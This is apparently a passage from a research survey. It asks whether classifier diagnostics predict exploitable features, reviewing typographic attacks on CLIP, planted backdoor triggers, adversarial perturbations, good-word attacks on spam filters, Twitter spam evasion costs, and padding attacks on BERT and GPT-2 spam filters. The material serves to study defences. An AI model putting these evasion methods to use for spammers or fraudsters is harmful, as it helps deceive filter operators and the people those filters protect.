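A diagnostic is useful for security if the features it ranks highest are the ones attackers can exploit most easily. Researchers have used weights to forecast evasion of spam filters and importance scores to guide attacks on fraud models. Image classifiers allow a more direct check, which is to paste a suspected cue into a picture and see how the classifier's output changes. The studies that come closest to properly testing whether diagnostics predict successful attacks each omit part of the test.

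### Comparing two rankings

A fair test has four steps:

1. Rank a set of features by the diagnostic, including some that it ranks low.
2. Build the cheapest working fake of each feature and add it to inputs that the classifier currently judges correctly, without changing their true label.
3. Record how often the classifier gives the decision the attacker wants, and what each attempt costs.
4. Compare the diagnostic's ranking with the ranking by cost per success.

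As with the spurious score, the cost of a success is the cost of an attempt, $p$, divided by the success rate, $s$. If the attacker also spends $S$ on finding the feature and makes $N$ attempts, the average rises to

$$\frac{p + S/N}{s}$$

Here are four invented features, leaving out the search cost $S$ for now:

| Feature | Diagnostic score | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
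| A | 0.9 | 40% | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 30% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.3 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.1 | 5% | 0.50 | 10.00 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of $n$ items agree. If $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks, the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The diagnostic scores and the success rates put the features in the same order, so their correlation is 1. Ranking the features by cost per success gives the order B, C, A, D, and the correlation with the diagnostic falls to 0.4. If a study reported only success rates, the diagnostic would look perfect, although its top feature costs 50 times as much to exploit as its second.

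The search cost matters most to small operations. If finding feature B costs 300, each success costs 1.10 over 1,000 attempts but about 0.10 over a million.

The test needs to include low-ranked features because a diagnostic can also miss features the classifier relies on. If a researcher fakes only the top-ranked feature and the attack succeeds, faking one of the untested features might have worked just as well.

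Some earlier studies carried out parts of this test. For the five MultiNLI cues from Ravuru and Srivastava's study discussed earlier, the rank correlation between odds ratio and effect on BERT is −0.3, though five cues are too few for a firm conclusion. Björkegren and colleagues measured real costs and responses in Kenya, but they had written the scoring rules themselves, so they did not need to diagnose which features the rules relied on.

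### Pasted objects and written words

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used descriptions of single neurons to construct attacks. For each of 512 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier, software searched for the logical formula, such as "water or river, and not blue", that best matched the parts of pictures where the neuron was most active. A formula's score was the area where the neuron was active and the formula was true, divided by the area where at least one of these held. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a loose match.

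Researchers planned attacks by looking for neurons that raised a class's score in response to unexpected features. One neuron that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room". Another raised the score for "swimming hole" when the water wasn't blue. Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", and this also worked on several other networks trained on the same pictures. Adding the igloo didn't work in the same way on other networks. An attacker who couldn't inspect the target could therefore have found the first weakness by studying a different network, but probably not the second.

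The method also worked on pairs of sentences. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis and raised the score for contradiction. When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model's answer changed from entailment to contradiction. The edit did change the correct answer, but from entailment to neutral.

Mu and Andreas give examples of attacks but no overall success rate. They varied the size and position of the pasted objects and found the igloo attack quite reliable and a fire-escape attack less so. The examples don't show how often a suspicious description leads to a working attack, or whether attacks based on neurons with unsuspicious descriptions would have worked as well.

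Another of their results is closer to a prediction, though of ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. They measured the correlation between how well a formula described each neuron and how accurate the model was on inputs that activated it. The correlation was −0.60 for sentence pairs, meaning the model made more mistakes when easily described neurons were active, but +0.31 for scenes. A neuron that follows a simple rule is a warning sign only if a simple rule can't solve the task.

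Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured success rates. They studied CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned to match pictures with captions. Many of its neurons respond to a thing in any form, including its written name. The researchers found words for their attacks in two ways: by inspecting neurons that seemed sensitive to text, and by trying the names of classes one after another. They then printed each word in eight fixed places on 1,000 pictures and counted how often a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to the target class. Four of the results were:

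| Target class | Added text | How they found it | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Inspecting neurons | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Trying class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Inspecting neurons | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Three dollar signs | Inspecting neurons | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Examining the neurons led to text that a search through class names would never have tried, such as "trash" and "meow", but it was a poor guide to how well that text would work. All three neurons looked promising, yet "trash" succeeded 2.6 times as often as the dollar signs. "Shark", which required no understanding of the model, did better than two of the three attacks based on neurons. The table also includes only attacks that worked reasonably well, so it doesn't show how many promising neurons did not yield an effective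 attack.

The share of pixels changed is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. OpenAI reports that photographs of handwriting often fool the model too, and a person can write "trash" on a piece of paper in seconds.

*Dyslexify* tests the diagnosis causally. It finds the attention heads that carry written text to CLIP's output and switches them off, which improved performance under attack by up to 22% without retraining. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) still describe models of this type as vulnerable to written words, and have published datasets of such attacks for testing the models.

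Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the step from analysing neurons to building attacks. Switching off one neuron reveals little because others compensate, so they calculated only each neuron's influence through later attention heads. When they replaced this influence with its average for every neuron in one layer, accuracy fell to 29.6%. The usual test, which replaces the neurons' activations, left accuracy at 52.3% and so understates the layer's contribution.

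CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so software can describe a neuron's influence in words. Some descriptions mix unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Gandelsman and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of one class that also contain concepts CLIP confuses with another class, and report that these pictures fooled CLIP at a significant rate. Anyone with a copy of the model could produce such pictures in bulk.

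### Attacks on thousands of pairs of classes

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested pasted objects on a much larger scale. For a pair of classes, such as envelopes and cartons, the software generated artificial patches that made the classifier mistake the first for the second. It then searched 265,457 natural images for those that produced similar activations inside the network, leaving out any that the classifier already associated with the second class. Finally, it pasted the 300 most similar images into pictures of the first class and kept the ten that worked best.

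| | Similar classes | Clothing mistaken for traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked at least half the time | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Pairs where some patch worked on at least one picture | 4,999 | 87 |

Some of the results are easy to describe. For instance, adding a cat to a picture of an envelope tended to make the classifier label the image "carton". But for an attacker who only wants the wrong label, pasting in a piece of the target object is simpler, and it worked better. After equally strict screening, 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class worked at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of the diagnosed patches. The comparison is a little unfair to the diagnosed patches, because the method deliberately excluded any that looked like the target.

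The artificial patches usually worked on more than half of the pictures, even for clothing and traffic objects, but only one in 1,000 natural patches did. Similar internal activations can therefore have different effects on the output.

The final step tests all 300 candidates on real pictures and discards 290, which also makes it hard to judge the diagnostic alone. Screening 300 random images the same way would show how much the similarity ranking improves on trial and error. The study did not estimate an attacker's costs. The search runs automatically, but someone still has to look at the results and work out what the successful patches have in common.

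### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 cues that they knew would fool a classifier, then measured whether diagnostic tools helped people find them. They planted each cue by training the classifier on a few mislabeled pictures that contained it.

| Type of trigger | Example | Altered training pictures | Success rate |
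|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A smiley face makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin makes it "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | A fork makes it a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than an edge detector, which just highlights outlines.

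The same study also tested nine tools that generate or search for images that produce the wrong label, without needing an example of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the resulting images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any single tool. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that only 43% of people had recognised it. Someone auditing a real classifier also wouldn't have a list of eight options to choose from.

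None of the tools reliably revealed the style triggers, even though the triggers fooled the classifier at least 82% of the time. Failing to find a trigger with these tools therefore doesn't mean that an attack would fail. Showing people the images from all nine tools gave the best overall result, but its lead over the best single tools could have been due to chance.

Casper and colleagues warn that real flaws may be harder to find than planted triggers, which tend to create unusually strong associations. On the other hand, the scoring gives no credit for finding flaws that nobody planted. The benchmark comes closer to measuring the effort a defender needs to find a flaw than what an attacker would gain from it. Like Adebayo and colleagues' user study, it tests whether people notice a flaw but not how hard the flaw would be to exploit.

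### Features too small to see

Much of the research on attacks concerns changes too small for a person to notice, such as altering every colour value in a picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier's resistance to such changes is a different property from its resistance to pasted objects.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain these attacks by features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and scale each feature $f$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature's usefulness is

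$$E[y\,f(x)]$$

Its usefulness under attack is

$$E\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. A feature is non-robust if the first figure is clearly positive and the second is negative. Suppose one feature has a usefulness of 0.4, but an attacker can always shift it by 0.5 in the wrong direction. Its usefulness under attack is −0.1. Another has a usefulness of 0.3 and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, which leaves 0.2. Ordinary training takes no account of attacks, so it favours the first feature.

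To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing classifier gave it a randomly chosen class. They labelled the picture with that class and trained a new classifier on the results. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), using small photographs in ten classes. The new classifier correctly labelled 62.0% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label was always the class after the true one in the list, so the visible contents consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 33.4%.

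Non-robust features aren't necessarily proxies. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Some tiny-change attacks exploit blind spots in one particular trained network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, rather than non-robust features. To tell the two kinds of attack apart, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changed the copies' answers, the attack had probably manipulated a feature of the data that all the networks had learned. They measured the change on a scale where 0 means the copies' answers stayed the same and 1 means they changed as much as between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

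The table counts successful attacks that scored below 0.1 as bugs. Adversarial training, in the last two columns, means training the network on pictures that an attack has altered.

| Largest change (steps out of 255) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Bugs, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Bugs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
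| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Very small attacks mostly exploit bugs, and larger ones mostly exploit features. This matters when an attacker can't inspect the target and has to practise on a substitute, because a bug in the substitute will seldom exist in the target. Small changes to the picture also often undo attacks that exploit bugs. Crawford and colleagues built attacks designed to fool one network and none of its copies, then applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes. The network went back to the correct answer for 86% of these pictures, compared with 4.5% for standard attacks.

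Writing "trash" on a picture changes only about 8% of the pixels, but it can change them by any amount, so it resembles neither kind of attack. A good score against tiny changes is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable a classifier is to visible fakes that are easy to make.

### When protection increases reliance on the background

Adversarial training can even increase a classifier's reliance on proxies. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved this for linear models. If the attacker's total change to the input is at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change in a linear score with weights $\theta$ is

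$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q$$

where the norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ is a measure of the weights' overall size that depends on how the limit is defined. Suppose a core feature and a proxy always have the same value in the training data. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature gives the same predictions as putting 0.5 on each, but the two models differ under attack:

| What the limit applies to | Largest change in score, core feature only | Largest change in score, weight split equally |
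|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | $\varepsilon$ | $0.5\,\varepsilon$ |
| Euclidean length of the change | $\varepsilon$ | $0.71\,\varepsilon$ |
| Largest single change | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Under the first two limits, adversarial training favours the split weights, because the attacker then has to divide the same budget between two features. But the model now relies on a proxy that it didn't need. An attacker who can fake the proxy by $d$ units now raises the score by $0.5d$, when before this would have had no effect.

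Under the third limit, splitting the weight helps only if the proxy varies on a larger scale. If the proxy's values are three times as large, a weight of one third on the proxy alone gives the same predictions, and the attacker can move the score by only $\varepsilon/3$.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. For half of them, training limited the Euclidean length of the adversarial change to each image, and for the other half it limited the largest single change. In one test, pasting objects onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten Euclidean models than for ordinarily trained ones. For one network design, the relative loss of accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, all ten Euclidean models had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds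 than ordinary models did.

The effect was weaker for the other ten models, which had the same kind of limit that Crawford and colleagues used. Five of them did worse than ordinary models on random backgrounds, and six had a larger gap on Waterbirds.

Adversarially trained models are less accurate in general, which could explain some of these losses. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested the models on two other kinds of difficult picture. On blurred or noisy pictures, the models' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their ordinary accuracy. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, it fell further than that, as increased reliance on the background would predict. Backgrounds are often easy to fake, since someone photographing a banned item for an online listing can choose what to put behind it.

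A proxy can also make a classifier look safer than it is. In another experiment, the researchers tinted small photographs slightly red or green, mostly according to their class. The more closely the tint matched the class, the more accurate the trained classifier was under attacks that made only tiny changes to the pictures. However, the test pictures kept their tints, whereas in practice anyone can change a picture's tint by putting a colour filter over it.

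## Spam

Spam filtering is one of the few cases where researchers predicted a classifier's weakness from its weights and then measured how much different attackers could gain from it. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) compared two filters trained on the same mail. A good word attack adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message without changing the sales pitch.

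### Two filters, one kind of rule

One filter used naive Bayes, which treats every word as separate evidence, much as Graham's filter did. It computes the log odds that a message is spam:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

$X_i$ is feature $i$, such as whether a certain word is present. Each word contributes a fixed amount to the sum, so the filter is a list of weights and a threshold. The other filter used maximum entropy (maxent), another name for logistic regression. Its odds are $\exp(\sum_i \lambda_i X_i)$, so its log-odds are also a weighted sum, which the filter compares with a threshold.

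Naive Bayes derives each word's weight from that word's own counts in spam and legitimate mail, whereas maxent adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible, so a word's weight also depends on the words that appear with it.

Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had volunteered to label, using nearly 290,000 features. They set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. This rate is high partly because the volunteers made labelling errors. At that setting, maxent missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen maxent.

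The weights were rescaled for comparison so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then provides 1% of the reduction that message needs to get through the filter, and adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

| Rescaled weight | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards spam | 0.13 | 0.54 |
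| Strongest towards legitimate | −0.13 | −0.63 |
| Average towards spam | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Average towards legitimate | −0.024 | −0.023 |

Two words with weights near the maxent filter's extreme for "legitimate" would be enough to get the median message past it, while the naive Bayes filter would require at least eight words. The weights therefore suggest that maxent is easier to attack. But the two filters' average weights towards "legitimate" are almost equal, so this prediction depends on the attacker finding the extreme words.

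### Guessing without feedback

Lowd and Meek first considered an attacker who can't test messages against the filter. Such an attacker might add random dictionary words, or the most common words in ordinary English. A better-informed attacker would collect some spam, which is easy to do, and choose words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam. The table shows how many words from each list the attacker would need to add to get the median blocked message past the filter, estimated from the typical weight of the words on that list.

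| Word list | Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | News articles | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Common words | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Common words | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Common words | Usenet discussions | 898 | 845 |
| Common in English, rarer in spam | News articles | 112 | 735 |
| Common in English, rarer in spam | Written English | 133 | 305 |
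| Common in English, rarer in spam | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Common in English, rarer in spam | Usenet discussions | 257 | 149 |

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to both filters. Spammers had already been padding their messages with random words, so an unusual word had become weak evidence of spam.

Naive Bayes was easier to attack than maxent on five of the eight lists, contrary to what one would expect from the weights. This is probably because naive Bayes does almost the same calculation as comparing a word's frequency in ordinary English with its frequency in spam, so an attacker can approximate its weights from public text. Maxent's weights depend on how words occur together, which is harder to guess from counts of single words.

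The ranking of the four sources also reversed completely between the filters, with news articles giving the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maxent. An attacker who didn't know which filter was in use would need about 256 words for a list that worked on both, instead of 112 or 149.

### Testing words against the filter

An attacker with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones it blocks. Lowd and Meek simulated a basic search, which starts from a message that only just counts as spam and looks for single words that release it. A longer search also ranks those words by strength. These are the best results for each kind of attack:

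| Attack | Words, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words, maxent | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Basic search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Longer search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

With feedback, maxent was much easier to attack, as expected from its weights. The weights accurately measured reliance throughout, but they predicted which filter was more exploitable only for attackers who could use feedback to search. The comparison covers only two filters, so it can't show how often the ranking reverses depending on whether attackers have feedback.

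Lowd and Meek also trained a maxent filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. In a brief test, both filters were more vulnerable when their thresholds blocked 5% of legitimate mail than when they blocked 10%. Most users would tolerate far less than 5%, so attackers may need fewer words than the counts above to defeat a filter in normal use.

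Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how many messages the attacker will send. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. For a rough calculation from their figures, suppose each added word puts off some readers, and that the spammer's resulting loss per message is 1% of the expense of sending one test. Against maxent, the basic search saves 129 words per message and is worthwhile after about 3,300 messages. The longer search saves only 11 more words, so it is better only after about 590,000. Against naive Bayes, the corresponding figures are 5,800 and 196,000.

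Spammers have reason to search much more thoroughly for a way past a filter shared by millions of people than past one trained on a single person's mail. This supports Graham's argument for personal filters.

### The cheapest change that gets through

In their companion paper on adversarial learning, Lowd and Meek proposed a direct measure of how hard a filter is to evade. Let $a(x)$ be what it costs the attacker to send message $x$ instead of the message they would ideally send, and let $c(x) = 0$ mean that the filter accepts it. The minimal adversarial cost is

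$$\text{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x\,:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

This measure accounts for how much the classifier relies on a feature and how hard the feature is to fake, but not for the effort of finding the easiest change. When features can take any value, the easiest way to evade the classifier is to change only the one that shifts its score most for a given effort. A word can only be added or removed, so a spammer usually has to change several.

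Lowd and Meek proved that, in a linear filter based on words, deciding whether a given word can ever change the decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. But an attacker doesn't need the complete list of influential words that an auditor would want. If all changes are equally hard to make, an efficient search can always find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts with a set of changes that works, drops any that aren't needed, and replaces two changes with one wherever it can. If a solution less than half as large existed, its strongest change would lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current set combined, so another replacement would be possible.

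In experiments on the Hotmail filters, the search did better than this guarantee. Each added or disguised word counted as one change.

| Words the attacker could use | Changes, naive Bayes | Test messages | Changes, maxent | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |

These figures are medians, and at least half of the solutions were within 17% of the minimum. Limiting the search to common words cut the number of tests by about 90% but required 11 more changes for naive Bayes and 2 more for maxent. The hardest messages in the full-dictionary search needed 723 changes for naive Bayes and 49 for maxent.

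The medians exclude the runs in which the search never started, 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maxent. In those runs, swapping words in the email body never changed the filter's decision in a usable way, probably because other features, such as the headers, had too much influence. Counting every change equally is also unrealistic because, as Lowd and Meek point out, removing the product's name would hurt a sales pitch more than removing most other words.

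### What retraining does

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. Giving random wrong answers doesn't stop a search, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. To test retraining, they took word lists from the two searches and added up to 100 words to each spam message, stopping as soon as it passed the filter. They retrained the filters on 5,000 messages, with these words added to the spam, and tested them on another 5,000.

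| Filter | Word list | Fall in blocked spam, before retraining | Fall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Basic search | 62.5% | −0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | Longer search | 87.2% | −1.4% |
| Maxent | Basic search | 99.8% | −0.3% |
| Maxent | Longer search | 99.9% | 0.15% |

A negative figure means the filter blocked more spam than before the attack. Retraining removed almost all the benefit of the word lists, even for maxent, which had let nearly everything through.

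However, the researchers report no new search against the retrained filters, and they chose the weight for the new examples that worked best on test data. Their conclusion also depends on the defender being faster than the attacker, which they "assume (and hope!)". Retraining shortens the time a word list works, so the attacker can send fewer messages for each search. By the earlier formula, retraining twice as often doubles the search effort per message, but it doesn't make the words any harder to add.

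Learning from padded spam can also harm legitimate mail, because the filter starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which this made a filter block more legitimate messages. It also describes a proposed remedy of treating common words as neutral and trusting a word only if an attacker is unlikely to guess that it belongs to the recipient's vocabulary. Graham's "Lisp" would qualify. This approach weights words partly by how hard they are for an attacker to find, since all of them are about equally easy to type.

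### Pricing the features of Twitter accounts

Filters for social networks can use features of the sender's account, which vary much more than words do in how hard they are to fake. Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011), in *Die Free or Live Hard?*, collected nearly 500,000 Twitter accounts and identified 2,060 that spread links to phishing sites or malicious software. They rebuilt three earlier detectors, of which the best caught 73% of the spam accounts and the worst caught 51%.

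The accounts the detectors missed had more followers and tweets than other spam accounts. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence of evasion, and show that websites were selling followers and tools for rewording tweets. The pattern alone is weaker evidence of evasion, because a detector that relies on follower counts will miss spam accounts with many followers, however they got them.

They defined the robustness of a feature $F$ as the cost of evading it minus the profit from doing so:

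$$R(F) = C(F) - P(F)$$

One of their features is the number of accounts a user follows divided by the user's own followers. Spammers follow many strangers to get noticed, so their ratio tends to be high. If a spammer wants to follow $N$ accounts and the detector tolerates a ratio of $T$, the robustness is

$$R = \frac{N}{T}\,c - N\,p$$

where $c$ is the price of a follower and $p$ is the profit from following one more account. Eight websites charged between $0.0049 and $0.049 per follower. In a worked example, Harkreader (2012), in *Playing Hide-and-Seek with Spammers*, assumed that $T = 2$ and that one in every 1,000 followed accounts becomes a victim. The spammer then has to buy 500 followers per victim, which costs $23.50 at $0.047 each, or $2.45 at the lowest price. Harkreader argues that this is trivial compared with the thousands of dollars a thief can take from one victim, though the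 rate of one in 1,000 is only an assumption.

Yang and colleagues rated 24 features in this way: 14 low, 6 medium and 4 high. The table gives their reasons for the high ratings.

| Feature | Why it is hard to fake |
|---|---|
| Account age | Nobody can change the creation date, and one established account had a price of $1,550 |
| How often an account's neighbours are connected to each other | The spammer would have to pick groups of friends instead of arbitrary strangers |
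| How often the account lies on the shortest path between two others | Following unrelated people creates such paths, so avoiding them limits the choice of victims |
| Accounts followed, divided by those accounts' median number of followers | About half of the followed accounts would have to be popular ones |

Most of these ratings are judgements, because the researchers had prices for followers but no figures for profit. In a later version, *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013), they acknowledge that better estimates would require research on what spammers earn and what losing an account costs them. The ratings also don't always match the researchers' arguments. For example, the ratio of followed accounts to followers has a medium rating, although they write that spammers can evade it for little money.

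### Costly features and evasive accounts

Yang and colleagues combined eight existing features with ten new ones, of which three were rated high, four medium and three low. In the 2013 tests, adding the new features raised one type of classifier's detection rate from 73.7% to 84.8% and lowered its false alarm rate from 1.3% to 0.4%. Harkreader reports that the new detector caught most of the spam accounts that earlier ones had missed. A group of "super evasive" accounts escaped every detector.

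The improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from the features that were hardest to fake. Harkreader ranked 18 features by how well each separated ordinary accounts from spam accounts that had evaded at least one earlier detector. The averages here use his chi-square ranking, which orders features by how strongly each is associated with the label.

| Robustness rating | Number of features | Average rank (1 is best) | Range |
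|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 13.5 | 9–18 |
| Medium | 5 | 7.6 | 1–15 |
| Low | 9 | 8.8 | 3–16 |

A feature can be hard to fake and still do little to identify spammers. However, these ranks measure each feature separately, so they could miss one that helps only in combination with others.

The two best features measured automation: the share of an account's tweets that came from unregistered programs, and the share of those tweets that contained links. Both had a medium rating because the researchers assumed a spammer would otherwise have to post by hand. But Twitter labeled only unregistered programs, so registering one might have been enough to remove the label. The "evasive" accounts had evaded detectors that mostly used other features, so their owners may have had no reason yet to hide the automation. The test therefore shows that the new features were informative before spammers responded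 to them, but not how long they would remain so.

In a separate trial on 3,500 unlabelled accounts, the detector flagged 70. Yang and colleagues report that 88.6% of these flags were correct, but that figure includes 25 advertisers as well as 37 spammers. Their definition of spam excluded advertisers who didn't post malicious content, by which only 53% of the flagged accounts were spammers.

### Language models as spam filters

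A filter built on a language model can use word order and context, so a list of unrelated words might affect it less. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested this on the small, older models GPT-2 and BERT. They trained a linear classifier on emails from the energy company Enron and used it to find 11 good words. They added these words to spam, either as a list or in a sentence, and gave the messages to the language models. The table shows how much spam the fully trained models missed.

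| Position of the added text | GPT-2, list | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, list | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Start of the email | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| End of the email | 5.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The effect of position may simply come from cutting the emails short. Both models received only the first 32 tokens of each email, where a token is a word or part of one. The added words included rare names such as "kaminski" and "enrononline", which probably split into several tokens each, so adding them at the start could have pushed most of the spam past the cut-off. Tang and Li instead attribute the effect to the way early text shapes a model's reading of later text, but this fits BERT poorly because BERT reads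 in both directions. If the cut-off is responsible, the 100% figures show a serious weakness, but a developer could fix it by letting the filter read the whole message.

The good words are peculiar to the dataset, like "george" in Spambase. An outsider would be unlikely to guess them, and Tang and Li found them by using mail from the same company. The models also did badly on mail from other sources. BERT trained on messages from a linguistics mailing list missed 19% of the spam in the Enron data and blocked 40% of the legitimate mail. Tang and Li describe this test as data poisoning, but nobody tampered with the training data. It is closer to Fomin's test of leaving out a whole dataset, and it also suggests that the filters rely on cues specific to one collection.

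Salman, Basta and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on text messages in *SpaLLM-Guard*. GPT-4, given only a description of the task, missed 14.3% of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate messages. Mixtral, an open model trained further on labelled messages, missed 1.9% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. The researchers then disguised common spam words by changing single characters, adding spaces or inserting invisible symbols. They report that most, but not all, of the models resisted these changes, and that the additional training made models more robust.

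Disguising a word only removes a sign of spam, so a filter that withstands it may still be fooled by padding. Neither study shows how well padding works against newer models, which are much more capable than the ones tested.

The errors reported in *SpaLLM-Guard* suggest that these filters rely partly on tone. When Salman and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the larger Llama 2 model often flagged urgent but harmless messages as scams. DeepSeek and Mixtral missed scams written to look like legitimate messages, including some with links or urgent requests. A scammer can easily write in a calmer tone, but a less urgent message may persuade fewer people.

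According to a 2019 review cited by Tang and Li, Google's Gmail filters catch 99.9% of spam. Like the miss rate of Graham's filter, this figure doesn't measure how often a determined spammer succeeds. The same review reports that the filters also use Google Safe Browsing, which identifies dangerous web addresses regardless of how the message is worded.

### Cheap machine-written text

Adding good words hurts the spammer largely by putting readers off. Tang and Li point out that padding works best at the start of an email, where the recipient is most likely to notice it and stop reading. Suppose padding at the start gets every message through but loses three quarters of the readers, so the spammer reaches 25% of the possible audience. If padding after the first sentence gets 35% of messages through and loses half the readers, the spammer reaches 17.5%. A natural-sounding opening that contained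 the same words and lost no readers would reach the whole audience, four times as many people as the clumsy padding at the start.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek expected spammers to hide word lists in plausible text by copying suitable paragraphs from the internet or using a language model. Language models now make this easy. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two automated systems that use language models to decide how to change each text so that another model misclassifies it, while the text still reads naturally and keeps a similar meaning. Such tools make rewriting a message cheaper and less damaging to its purpose, so features based on wording alone become easier to fake.

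A language model can suggest thousands of versions of a message, but it helps spammers much less with other tasks. They still need accounts protected by the filter to find out which versions get through. The model can't make a new account older or persuade strangers to follow it back. The message also has to tell the victim where to click, call or pay. When Salman and colleagues disguised spam for their tests, they left the links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged.

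## Fraud

A spammer can add almost any word to a message, but a fraudster has less freedom to change the records that fraud detectors use. These records are usually tables in which each row describes a payment, a website or an account, and each column holds one feature, such as the amount, the type of device or the number of past transactions. Rules limit some of the entries. For example, an amount can't be negative, and a phishing site (a copy of a genuine site, made to collect passwords) can't use a web address that somebody else owns. Other entries cost money to change, because the fraudster has to buy another card or an older account. The fraud also has to bring in more than these changes cost.

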